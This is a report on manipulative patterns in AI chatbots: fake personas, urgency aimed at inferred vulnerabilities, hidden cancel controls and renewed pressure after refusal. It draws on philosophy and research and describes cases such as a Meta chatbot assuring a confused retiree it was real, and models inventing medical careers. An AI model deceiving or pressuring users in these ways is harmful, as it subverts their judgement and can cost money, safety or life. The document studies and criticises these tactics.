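# Manipulation Patterns in AI-Generated Interaction: Fake Personas, Urgency Aimed at Vulnerability, Hidden Decline Controls and Repeated Pressure After Refusal

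## What the four patterns are and where they come from

People now buy, subscribe and disclose personal details through AI systems. Most are chatbots, and some compose whole messages and screens. These systems can push people toward a choice by getting around their judgement. This report covers four ways they can do this: using a fake persona, creating urgency around a weakness the system has inferred, hiding the way to say no, and continuing to press after a refusal.

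An invented case shows all four patterns. Dana pays for a budgeting app, and one night she tells its chatbot that she wants to cancel. The chatbot, a language model, signs its reply as "Claire", a debt counsellor of eleven years who once nearly lost her own flat (fake persona). Dana asks what will happen to her data. The chatbot answers in half a line, then offers a half-price renewal that ends at midnight and adds that this would be a bad month to be without help. The deadline is false, and Dana has never mentioned debt. The system inferred it from two questions she once asked about overdraft fees (urgency aimed at an inferred vulnerability). The two buttons below the message are "Keep my plan" and "Remind me tomorrow", while cancelling requires a typed command that the chat never shows (hidden decline control). Dana types, "No. Cancel it, please," and the chatbot offers her a free month.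 When she refuses that too, it asks whether she is giving up on her savings the way she did in March (repeated pressure after refusal).

A persona is the character a system presents, with its name, history, profession and apparent feelings. Many personas are harmless, and a bank's chatbot can have a name and a cheerful manner without misleading anyone. Claire is a fake because of the eleven years and the flat. An inferred vulnerability is a weakness or passing state, such as debt, grief or loneliness, that a system works out about someone who may never have stated it. A decline control is any means of refusing, leaving or cancelling, including a sentence typed to a chatbot, so "Cancel it, please" should have been enough. Repeated pressure includes requests repeated in another form as well as those repeated unchanged, so the free month counts even though it was a new offer.

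### Dark patterns on fixed pages

These patterns predate chatbots. In July 2010, while preparing a conference talk, the user-experience designer Harry Brignull asked other designers for examples of what he proposed calling dark patterns. Bad design usually comes from laziness or mistakes, but Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, meant designs made with care, and with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do. His first examples included low-cost airlines that added insurance to the basket unasked, and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He left out plain scams because he was interested in the tricks of respectable companies. The same year he opened a public catalogue of dark patterns, darkpatterns.org, which is now deceptive.design, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*. In this report, a dark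 pattern is a design that steers users toward what benefits the provider and against their own interests, by altering their options or their information.

The pre-ticked box is the simplest kind. People tend to stick with defaults, so the company gets consent from everyone who does not notice the box. *Dark Patterns*, Brignull's article for web designers in A List Apart, describes a subtler version. The form had two boxes about marketing, only one of them worded with a double negative. Customers gave away some permissions whether they ignored both boxes or carefully ticked both. If the company runs an A/B test, showing different designs to different visitors and keeping whichever gets more sign-ups, this form will probably win. The company can end up with the trick without anyone intending it, and Brignull worried that over-zealous testing "may actually be causing the web to evolve toward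 dark patterns".

Countdown timers work by hurrying shoppers rather than by relying on their inattention. A clock on the page runs down to the end of a sale. *Chapter 15* of Brignull's later book, *Deceptive Patterns*, describes Hurrify, a timer add-on for online shops. By default, Hurrify restarted the campaign when its clock reached zero.

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how common such designs were. They built a crawler that added goods to the basket and went on to checkout, and ran it on about 53,000 product pages from about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11 percent of the sites. This is a minimum, because the search relied on text and covered only product, basket and checkout pages. The researchers also used the crawler to check 393 countdown timers every four hours for five days.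 They found that 157 were false, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer continued after the timer ran out. They also found 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel and 169 cases of confirm-shaming, where the option to refuse is worded to make people feel ashamed of choosing it, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price".

These figures come from a list of sites drawn up in 2018, so they don't give a current rate, but they do show how old the four patterns are. The crawl even includes a precedent for Claire, a shop that announced recent purchases under fictitious names and places. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early academic taxonomy by Gray and colleagues that already had a category for repeated pressure, called "nagging".

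### How a language model writes a reply

A programmer decided what each line of a countdown timer's code does, but Claire's messages come from a language model. Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* contrasts conventional software, which follows explicit step-by-step instructions, with ChatGPT, which runs on a neural network that learned from billions of words of ordinary language. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains that, at its most basic, such a model takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and calculates what is most likely to come next. The model produces a word or a piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The choice of each word usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

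What counts as "likely" depends first on training. OpenAI describes pre-training a model on a vast amount of human knowledge over months, then adjusting it toward human values and preferences. A common way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training strengthens the ones that score well. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, point out that developers can tune a model to encourage continued interaction, take a friendly or deferential tone, or subtly steer users toward preferred products. Such training selects sentences by their results, as the A/B test did with checkboxes. If the score were the number of subscribers who stay, training would favour whatever wording keeps them, even if no one at the company had asked for messages that make users feel guilty.

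The next source is the system prompt, text that the company running the app places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The model receives it along with everything the user types. A line such as "You are Claire, an experienced debt counsellor; make two offers before you process any cancellation" would probably be enough to produce two of the four patterns.

A model does not ordinarily remember one conversation when it starts the next. Instead, the product around it stores old chats, or notes about the user, and copies what seems relevant into the new prompt. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT, for instance, saves chats by default unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary one. Such storage could bring two questions about overdraft fees, and the mention of March, into a conversation about cancelling. Dana's two buttons may have nothing to do with the model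 and could be ordinary page design around a chat window. Dark patterns in chatbot products will often combine the model's output with the design of the product around it.

### Three differences from a fixed page

An AI system composes its messages during the conversation. Mathur and colleagues could catch false timers because the page was still there four hours later. The line about midnight exists only in Dana's conversation, and a tester who opens the same app may never get it. Quite possibly no person wrote or approved that line, which makes intent hard to establish. Shi and colleagues therefore drop intent from the definition and look at the observable effect on users. They define a dark pattern in a language model as a manipulative or deceptive strategy, "whether intentional or emergent", that steers users toward beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt.

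Joshi and colleagues also leave intent aside, but they add a caution that seems right. Platforms differ in which dark patterns they show, which suggests that design choices underlie the patterns even when nobody planned a particular sentence. Unintended manipulation was possible on the web too, although Shi and colleagues treat it as one of the things that set language models apart. A shop that kept whichever checkbox performed best in testing could end up with a trick that nobody had planned.

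A model can also write a different message for each user, based on what that user has typed, whereas a website can choose among versions prepared in advance. Shi and colleagues add that memory and long conversations let small nudges build up, so each message can seem minor on its own.

Generated interaction can also adapt to the reason a user gives for refusing. On a web page, clicking "No thanks" closes the box, though another may appear later. In a chat, a typed refusal becomes part of the next prompt. If Dana writes that the app costs too much, the chatbot can try to keep her by offering a discount, and if she writes that she has no time for it, the chatbot can offer a pause. The same ability could also serve her. Some of the shops in the 2019 crawl let customers cancel only by calling customer service, and a chatbot that cancelled on request would be a great improvement.

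The two kinds of interaction overlap somewhat, since a model can also write the fixed page. Shi and colleagues cite work by Krauß and colleagues in which ChatGPT put deceptive elements into web designs, including layouts that play on the fear of missing out. Nobody had asked for these elements, and ChatGPT gave no warning about them.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology's taxonomy

Joshi and colleagues tried to apply the whole catalogue of web tricks to chatbots. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit that works on digital civil liberties, published their study on 29 May 2026. It covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or romance.

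The researchers reviewed the literature on dark patterns in other technologies, such as websites and games, and kept the patterns relevant to chatbots. They worked out how each one could appear in a chatbot and looked for initial evidence in current products. They then grouped the resulting 37 patterns into five families. The last column of the table shows where the four patterns fit among these families, with CDT's own names in brackets.

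| Family | Patterns | What it covers | Where the four patterns fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Collecting and keeping more personal data than the user meant to give | Hidden decline controls (Difficult to Delete) |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | A false or slanted picture of the chatbot, the choices or the facts | Fake personas (Misrepresenting, Impersonation, Obviously Faking Capabilities); hidden decline controls (Reduced Friction, Bad Defaults) |
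| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Holding people in conversation longer than they intended | None directly |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Simulated feeling, and the attachment it creates | Fake personas (Playacting); urgency aimed at a vulnerability (Targeting Users when Vulnerable); pressure on people who try to leave (Agents Playing on Emotion, Confirm-shaming) |
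| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Getting people to spend money | Urgency and repeated offers (Pressured Selling) |

The four patterns fit these categories only loosely. Fake personas are spread over two families, and repeated pressure after refusal has no entry of its own. Pressured Selling includes repetitive offers, whether or not the customer has already refused. Agents Playing on Emotion is closer, since it includes guilt at the moment of leaving. Shi and colleagues compiled a separate list of eleven types, partly from reports of real incidents, but it also omits pressure after refusal. This is a little odd, since web taxonomies included nagging years ago.

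A pattern's inclusion on the list also doesn't prove that it is in use. Joshi and colleagues include Targeting Users when Vulnerable but write that they have no evidence at present of companies using it. Some of their examples come from the press and existing platforms, and others from prompts they tried themselves. Because a model's answers vary between sessions, they ask readers to treat the examples as "indicative demonstrations" of how a pattern can look, not as reproducible output. The number 37 is therefore a count of the kinds of trick, not a measure of how often someone like Dana would meet one. Luria made a stronger claim in an interview for 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, saying that dark patterns are common and shape people's interactions with "all the major AI chatbot interfaces". She may well be right, but a set of chosen examples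 can't establish that. Measuring how often the patterns occur would require putting many prompts to the same systems repeatedly.

The list is also broad. It includes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents with confidence and are often plain errors. Another entry covers a chatbot that asks for room dimensions after a question about furniture, as any competent decorator would. Joshi and colleagues accept that users may want some of these designs, and that many become worrying mainly in combination. They name Agents Playing on Emotion, Targeting Users when Vulnerable and Sneaky Purchases as examples of practices to avoid entirely. For the cases in between, distinguishing the decorator's question from data extraction requires an account of what manipulation is, which a catalogue of forms does not provide.

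## What makes influence manipulative

A decorator can ask for the size of a room in the same words as a chatbot that is covertly collecting data. The difference must lie in how the words influence the person or in what the speaker intends, and philosophers have disagreed about this since at least the late 1970s. They agree on some related questions.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

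Suppose the budgeting app tries to persuade Dana to keep her subscription by showing her that its alerts saved her three overdraft fees last year, which together came to more than the subscription cost. If the figures are right, this is rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as giving relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence while being open about the goal. It works only if the evidence holds up when Dana examines it herself.

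The app could also withhold Dana's financial records until she renews. This is coercion, which works by restricting a person's options. Dana would fully understand her situation, but she would have no acceptable alternative to renewing.

The false midnight deadline is deception because it makes her believe something untrue. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Someone can also manipulate with truths, for instance by dwelling on a frightening fact that has little to do with the decision.

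Of the forms of influence close to manipulation, nudges are the most disputed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately built into a decision to help people choose better. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation might say that 90 percent of patients survive it rather than that 10 percent die, since some evidence suggests that fewer patients accept when they hear the second version. Defenders of nudging argue that choosing the more encouraging version is not manipulative, because the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other.

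The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) that the inevitability of some influence does not excuse every use of it. On a packed subway train, for example, passengers are bound to bump into one another. Jones uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Jones is at fault even though some bumping was inevitable. By the same reasoning, a company can't defend the order of its buttons by saying that one of them had to come first. Noggle reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

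### Rival definitions and their counterexamples

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects people in a way "they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. Sunstein opens the chapter on definitions in his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, with a case that fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words, and the company's researchers looked at whether the users' own displays of emotion changed. A user who felt gloomy that week had no practical way to trace the mood to Facebook.

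Some manipulation is done openly, though. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

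Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that this isn't manipulation. If she could not resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on bad reasons. This reply saves the definition, but Klenk points out that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a target who spots the trick has not been manipulated. Whether the app manipulated Dana would then depend on whether she noticed that the deadline was false. It would also suggest that teaching the public to spot tricks could abolish manipulation, however companies behaved. Defenders could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which avoids this problem but still leaves out the colleague with the drinks.

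Noggle's own theory, which he first set out in 1996, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's state of mind fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Nothing has to be hidden, since a guilt trip can produce more guilt than the facts justify even when the target sees what is going on.

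Nagging is harder to fit in. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) includes the example of a child who nags his parents for an ice cream. The parents may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings, and may just want some peace. Noggle revised the theory in response. In his 2025 book, he argues that pressure works when the target acts against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, giving in is a mistake, as a false belief is, and manipulation is influence that works by inducing mistakes. This probably describes many parents, but not all. By the fifth request, some may correctly judge that buying the ice cream is the sensible thing to do, because the nagging has made refusing more unpleasant.

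Sunstein's definition, which Klenk quotes from an earlier book, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This covers both the nagging and the drinks. But a shout of "Fire!" engages hardly any reflection, and few people would call it manipulative. Sunstein can reply that very little deliberation is sufficient in a burning building. Anyone applying the definition then has to know how much reflection a speaker should encourage in each situation, which is most of what the definition was supposed to settle. Klenk similarly complains that Sunstein relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence.

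Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is *careless* influence. His definition has two parts:

- The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Whether Dana is manipulated depends on why someone chose that way of influencing her, not on whether she has good reasons to renew. A salesman may sincerely believe that a car is right for the buyer and still manipulate her, if he would have used the same pitch even if it showed her none of the reasons to buy. Klenk applies this test to reminders from Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them to raise engagement even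 if they showed no such reason.

This account covers both hidden and open influence, but it also covers much of ordinary life. By this standard, a parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making a game of it is manipulating the child, and an advertising jingle is manipulative too. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions would count, but replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition, so whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question. The position is coherent, but it makes manipulation not much use as a warning sign, because ordinary selling would count as well.

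Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of which is essential. Anne Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Her approach suits the four patterns, which are easier to recognize than manipulation in general.

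### Four conditions of reflective choice

A reflective choice, as this report uses the term, meets four conditions:

1. The person has a true picture of who is speaking and for whom.
2. The person has the time and calm to weigh the matter.
3. Refusing is as easy as accepting.
4. A refusal settles the matter.

This arrangement is the report's own. Each pattern mainly undermines one condition. A fake persona misleads people about who is speaking, and urgency aimed at a vulnerability takes away the time and calm they need to decide. A hidden decline control makes refusing harder than accepting, and repeated pressure keeps a refusal from being final.

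Who a speaker represents matters as much as who the speaker is. Dana might give Claire's advice much less weight if she knew that it came from a company trying to keep her as a customer. Claire closely fits the philosopher Radim Belohrad's claim that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since a teenager nagging for a phone can be manipulative without hiding anything.

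In practice, people need time and calm for the kind of reflection Sunstein describes. Fear and shame can also draw their attention to the wrong thing, which is a separate fault in Noggle's theory. For example, if Dana is thinking about debt at ten at night, she is probably not comparing prices.

The condition about easy refusal concerns the situation more than the person's state of mind. Noggle illustrates the difference with a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower and makes a scene, so the police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. He has changed what the police believe and left the admitting officer no workable way to refuse, without changing the officer's mind about anything.

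Hiding the cancel command in a chat can also manipulate Dana. She may know what she wants and see what the company is doing, yet still be subscribed the next morning. A definition of manipulation limited to faulty beliefs or feelings would exclude this tactic. Sunstein calls it "sludge", which means making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it.

The requirement to accept a refusal as final comes from philosophers who think of manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor, but is no more convinced that the drug is a good idea. A chatbot that answers every "no" with another offer also makes refusing unpleasant, though mostly by taking up the user's time and irritating them.

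These four conditions do not define manipulation. A chatbot could introduce itself honestly as the company's sales assistant, wait patiently and cancel on request, and still lie about what the product does. None of the conditions covers this kind of ordinary deception. The patterns also overlap. When Claire asks whether Dana is giving up on her savings "the way she did in March", she both repeats a request that Dana has refused and makes it harder for Dana to think calmly.

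### Hard cases

Klenk quotes an example from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels the trip. Janice knows who is speaking and what he wants, but Mike takes away her calm. If she has already told him that she is going, he is also refusing to accept her answer. The case therefore meets the conditions for manipulation even though nothing is hidden.

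It is less clear how badly Mike behaves. He really is afraid, and a daughter might reasonably give that some weight. He also thinks her guilt is appropriate, so he would not be manipulating her under the 1996 version of Noggle's theory, which goes by the influencer's own standards. The same words would be harder to defend coming from a chatbot, because no frightened parent would be saying them.

Suppose the app warns Dana at nine in the evening that her rent leaves her account at midnight and that she is £80 short. The message is urgent and alarming, and it uses private information about her money troubles. It closely resembles the midnight renewal offer, except that this deadline is real and the company did not invent it. The condition about time and calm should therefore require that the *speaker* not take away time or calm that the situation allows. On that reading the warning passes easily,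 since it gives Dana three hours she would not otherwise have had. It would fail if it exaggerated the shortfall or used her alarm to sell her a loan.

People can endorse a nudge that makes one of their choices harder. In January, Dana asks the app to make her wait a day before withdrawing from her savings. When she tries to withdraw money in March, the app shows her that request and tells her to come back tomorrow. This seems to break two conditions, because the app makes withdrawing harder than leaving the money alone and doesn't take her first answer as final, but Dana asked for the delay herself.

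The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar but more troubling case. Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to do the right thing on balance, although a way without manipulation would have been better. Dana's app can avoid manipulation by keeping the rule fully visible and letting her end it with a day's notice.

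Dana has to endorse the nudge herself, knowing what she is endorsing. A company's guess that she would approve is not enough, because any manipulator can say that the target will be grateful later. If the nudge would stop working once someone explained it to her, that is a reason to doubt that she would endorse it, but not proof, since people sometimes ask friends to distract them.

### What intent can mean for a language model

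Researchers who study dark patterns disagree about whether intent belongs in the definition. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study of five AI companion apps, uses a definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer that applies "regardless of designer intent". Under this definition, an interface is a dark pattern if it changes either the user's information or the choice architecture in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user's welfare. Choice architecture means which options the user gets and how the designer orders, words and displays them.

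*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests whether dark patterns can mislead AI agents that browse the web for people. It takes the opposite view, requiring a dark pattern to be intentional, because intent separates a deceptive page from a poorly designed one. Akbulut and colleagues partly agree, since their definition of manipulation includes "deliberately" getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

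Both choices suit the studies they were made for. Cuvin and colleagues generated 600 of their 700 test tasks themselves, so they knew the intent behind most of their patterns. Rauh and colleagues could see only the apps' screens. Two researchers annotated each of the five apps in the main rounds of the study. The team recorded 87 dark patterns involving the flow of information and disagreed over four. This suggests that people can apply a definition that doesn't require intent fairly consistently, though the test wasn't strict because the researchers developed the questions together and compared notes afterwards.

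If the definition leaves out intent, a cancel link that breaks by accident counts as a dark pattern when the company profits from the subscriptions that people can't end. This seems right as a description of Dana's situation, since she is as stuck as she would be if someone had broken the app's link on purpose. But it is plainly inadequate for deciding whom to blame. Much of the disagreement about intent may come from using one definition both to describe the user's situation and to assign blame.

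Intent is hard to determine even in people. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty and look very much like an attempt to do so, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulation that a person aims to get their way and is reckless about the means.

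With a language model, intent is easiest to find in the system prompt. If the company has written "make two offers before you process any cancellation", the repeated pressure is deliberate and documented. Akbulut and colleagues also gave a model a covert goal through its prompt, then counted the manipulative cues in its output. They did not need to establish that the model itself was acting deliberately.

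It is less clear whether a system manipulates when the behaviour comes from training and no instruction mentions it. Noggle imagines an algorithm that works much like an A/B test and settles on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation never needs intent, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate because it has none, but he expects many people to dislike both answers. Some philosophers say instead that technology manipulates in a looser sense. Another possibility is to attribute the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

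This last answer seems the most useful for Dana's case. A company that trains a chatbot to retain subscribers, and never checks how its replies retain them, may not have wanted anyone to feel guilty about March. But it has still been careless about how it influences people, roughly as Klenk describes. We can also blame the company without settling what goes on inside the model.

In a weak sense, the trained model's sentences have a purpose of their own. If training strengthened guilt-inducing lines because they kept subscribers, the model produces those lines because they work. Similarly, moths have eyespots because the spots startled birds, though no moth planned them. Whether to call this "intent" is partly a matter of taste.

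Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons to people, because most AI systems could not grasp causes. If he was right, his definition might make nearly all influence by machines manipulative, including the true warning about Dana's rent. His premise is less plausible now, since a current model can set out Dana's reasons for and against renewing if she asks it to. That doesn't show that the model picks its words *because* they reveal those reasons to her, but a tester could check whether it does.

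Klenk's question about the Headspace reminders suggests a test. The tester would give the chatbot a second version of Dana's records, in which she has no debts and hasn't opened the app for months, and see whether it still writes that this would be a bad month to be without help. If the pitch stays the same without her reasons for renewing, those reasons didn't produce it. One such result could be a fluke, so the tester would need many versions and repeated runs. The test would show whether the chatbot's influence depends on the user's reasons, which is most of what Klenk's definition depends on. It would not show whether the model has awareness or desires.

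### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose Dana believes the false deadline and renews, and a month later one of the app's alerts saves her £90 in bank charges, leaving her better off. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer's definition of a dark pattern requires harm to the user's welfare, so the false deadline may not count as one.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate and tries to subvert it. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Dana has suffered process harm without outcome harm. The reverse can also happen. An accurate, patient sales pitch might convince her to renew a subscription that she then never uses, in which case she would lose money without having been manipulated.

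Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the process harm, its challenge to individual autonomy, more insidious. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two separate grounds for objecting to manipulation. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about those lives.

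On the welfarist argument, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to worry about the process. The company did not know that an alert would save Dana £90. It wanted her to renew whether or not the app helped her, and it would have used the same deadline on a customer who had no use for an alert. Over many customers, a method that ignores their reasons will probably leave a good number of them worse off.

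Some philosophers do not accept that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people usually still make their own choices, so they keep their autonomy, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. One reply is that false information makes people less able to reach their chosen goals, even when the choice remains theirs. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Her view may make little difference to how the four patterns are judged, since lying about who is giving advice, or preventing a customer from ending a contract, plausibly infringes a right.

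The distinction also affects how to describe failed attempts. If Dana sees through Claire and finds the cancel command, Susser and colleagues would say that the company tried to manipulate her and failed. For Akbulut and colleagues, the attempt can be harmful whatever its result. That seems closer to how Dana would see it, since she spent ten minutes getting past two offers and a remark about her savings.

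Attempts are also easier to study before a product is released, because testers can find them in a model's text, whereas measuring outcomes requires people whose beliefs or actions might change. Google DeepMind therefore measured attempts and outcomes separately in its experiments, as propensity (how often the model used manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions changed). The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold, partly because small losses to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

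## Fake personas

A persona is fake if it gives a person a false belief on which their trust or compliance depends. Claire's invented career makes her persona fake if Dana takes the advice because of it.

Most evidence covers only part of this definition. Tests can measure how often models make false claims about themselves, but not whether anyone would have acted differently if they had known the truth. Whether a persona meets the definition also depends on the user, since a character that fools one user can be obvious fiction to another.

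A fake persona may create a false belief about whether the speaker is human, what the speaker knows or feels, or how many people are speaking.

### False humans

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue left his home in New Jersey to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and believed was a woman. He was 76, had had a stroke some years earlier, and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and a transcript of about a thousand words.

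Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", and the chatbot started flirting. Later it told him that its feelings for him were more than sisterly. When he suggested meeting before going any further, it offered to come that weekend. He asked several times whether it was real, and the chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife and daughter could not talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

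He had some reason to think Billie was a person. Her messages appeared in the same inbox as those from his friends in Thailand, beside a woman's picture and the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. He came to believe that someone in New York was waiting for him, and he packed a bag. He could no longer judge whether there was anyone to visit. He had even asked whether Billie was real, and received a false answer.

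His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not said it was real. Nobody can test that now, and a man in his condition might have gone anyway. If she is right, his decision to go depended on the chatbot's claim in the way the definition requires.

Horwitz found that Meta's internal standards for chatbots, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict them from telling users they were real or from proposing meetings. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, according to a companion article in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of the reporting that won a 2026 prize. Probably nobody at Meta wanted Billie to invite a confused man to a made-up address, but four months after his death, the company's chatbots gave a Reuters reporter similar invitations and assurances.

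In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal uses a fake persona to build an intimate friendship by text over weeks, then steers the victim into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficked into the job. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose that industry because most men would not ask many questions about it.

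The researchers then tested whether a language model could do this work. Over seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were people. One was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its software added typos, broke long replies into short bursts, waited before answering and kept the agent offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46 percent) complied with the AI agent's request, and about four (18 percent) with the human partner's. Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI agent and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

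The sample was small, at 22 people, and the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they were not professional con artists. A more important limitation here is that both partners used invented profiles and no volunteer knowingly chatted with an AI. The study is good evidence that a model can keep up a false human persona for a week and get people to do things, but it doesn't show how much of the compliance came from the lie about being human. An equally attentive AI that admitted what it was might have done as well.

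### False experts

People who consult a doctor or a debt counsellor usually can't judge the advice directly, so they rely on the adviser's training. A title, a number of years in practice or a story about a past client suggests that the adviser has that training. When an AI invents these details, people can no longer judge how much its advice is worth. They give it more weight and may act on it without getting a second opinion. They may also think they have someone to complain to, since real professionals can lose their licences.

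In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), some of the platform's characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, and the company holds users' private conversations about their mental health. Someone who thinks they are talking to a therapist may disclose things they would not type into an entertainment app.

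A model given a professional role can invent a career to match. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, assigned 16 open-weight models a series of roles and asked questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 percent of their answers when they had no role or were prompted as AI assistants, but in only 36.2 percent when they had a professional role. One model in the role of a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. In the same conversation, it expressed uncertainty and acknowledged limits to its knowledge, which would probably have made the invented career more believable.

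Models acknowledged being AI in 60.1 percent of answers when playing a financial adviser, but in only 24.0 percent when playing a neurosurgeon. Diep used only one wording for each role, and the neurosurgeon's was grander, with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, so the gap may have little to do with medicine. Nobody in these conversations asked the models whether they were AI, so leaving it out was not the same as denying it, though a patient wouldn't normally ask a surgeon that question.

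Diep also tried to fix the problem with an extra line in the neurosurgeon prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |

So the models could mostly admit to being AI without giving up the role, but a general appeal to honesty did little. The specific instruction raised the rate by almost 90 percentage points in one model but lowered it by 8 in another. A company that wanted Claire to be honest about her career would do better to remove the invented career from her persona.

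### False feelings and needs

A companion chatbot may write that it was lonely all day, or that talking to the user has changed it. If the user believes this, the relationship seems mutual, and they may stay longer, reveal more or spend money out of kindness. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) cites earlier research on the companion app Replika in which some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's apparent needs. A user who feels this obligation can't judge what, if anything, they owe the chatbot.

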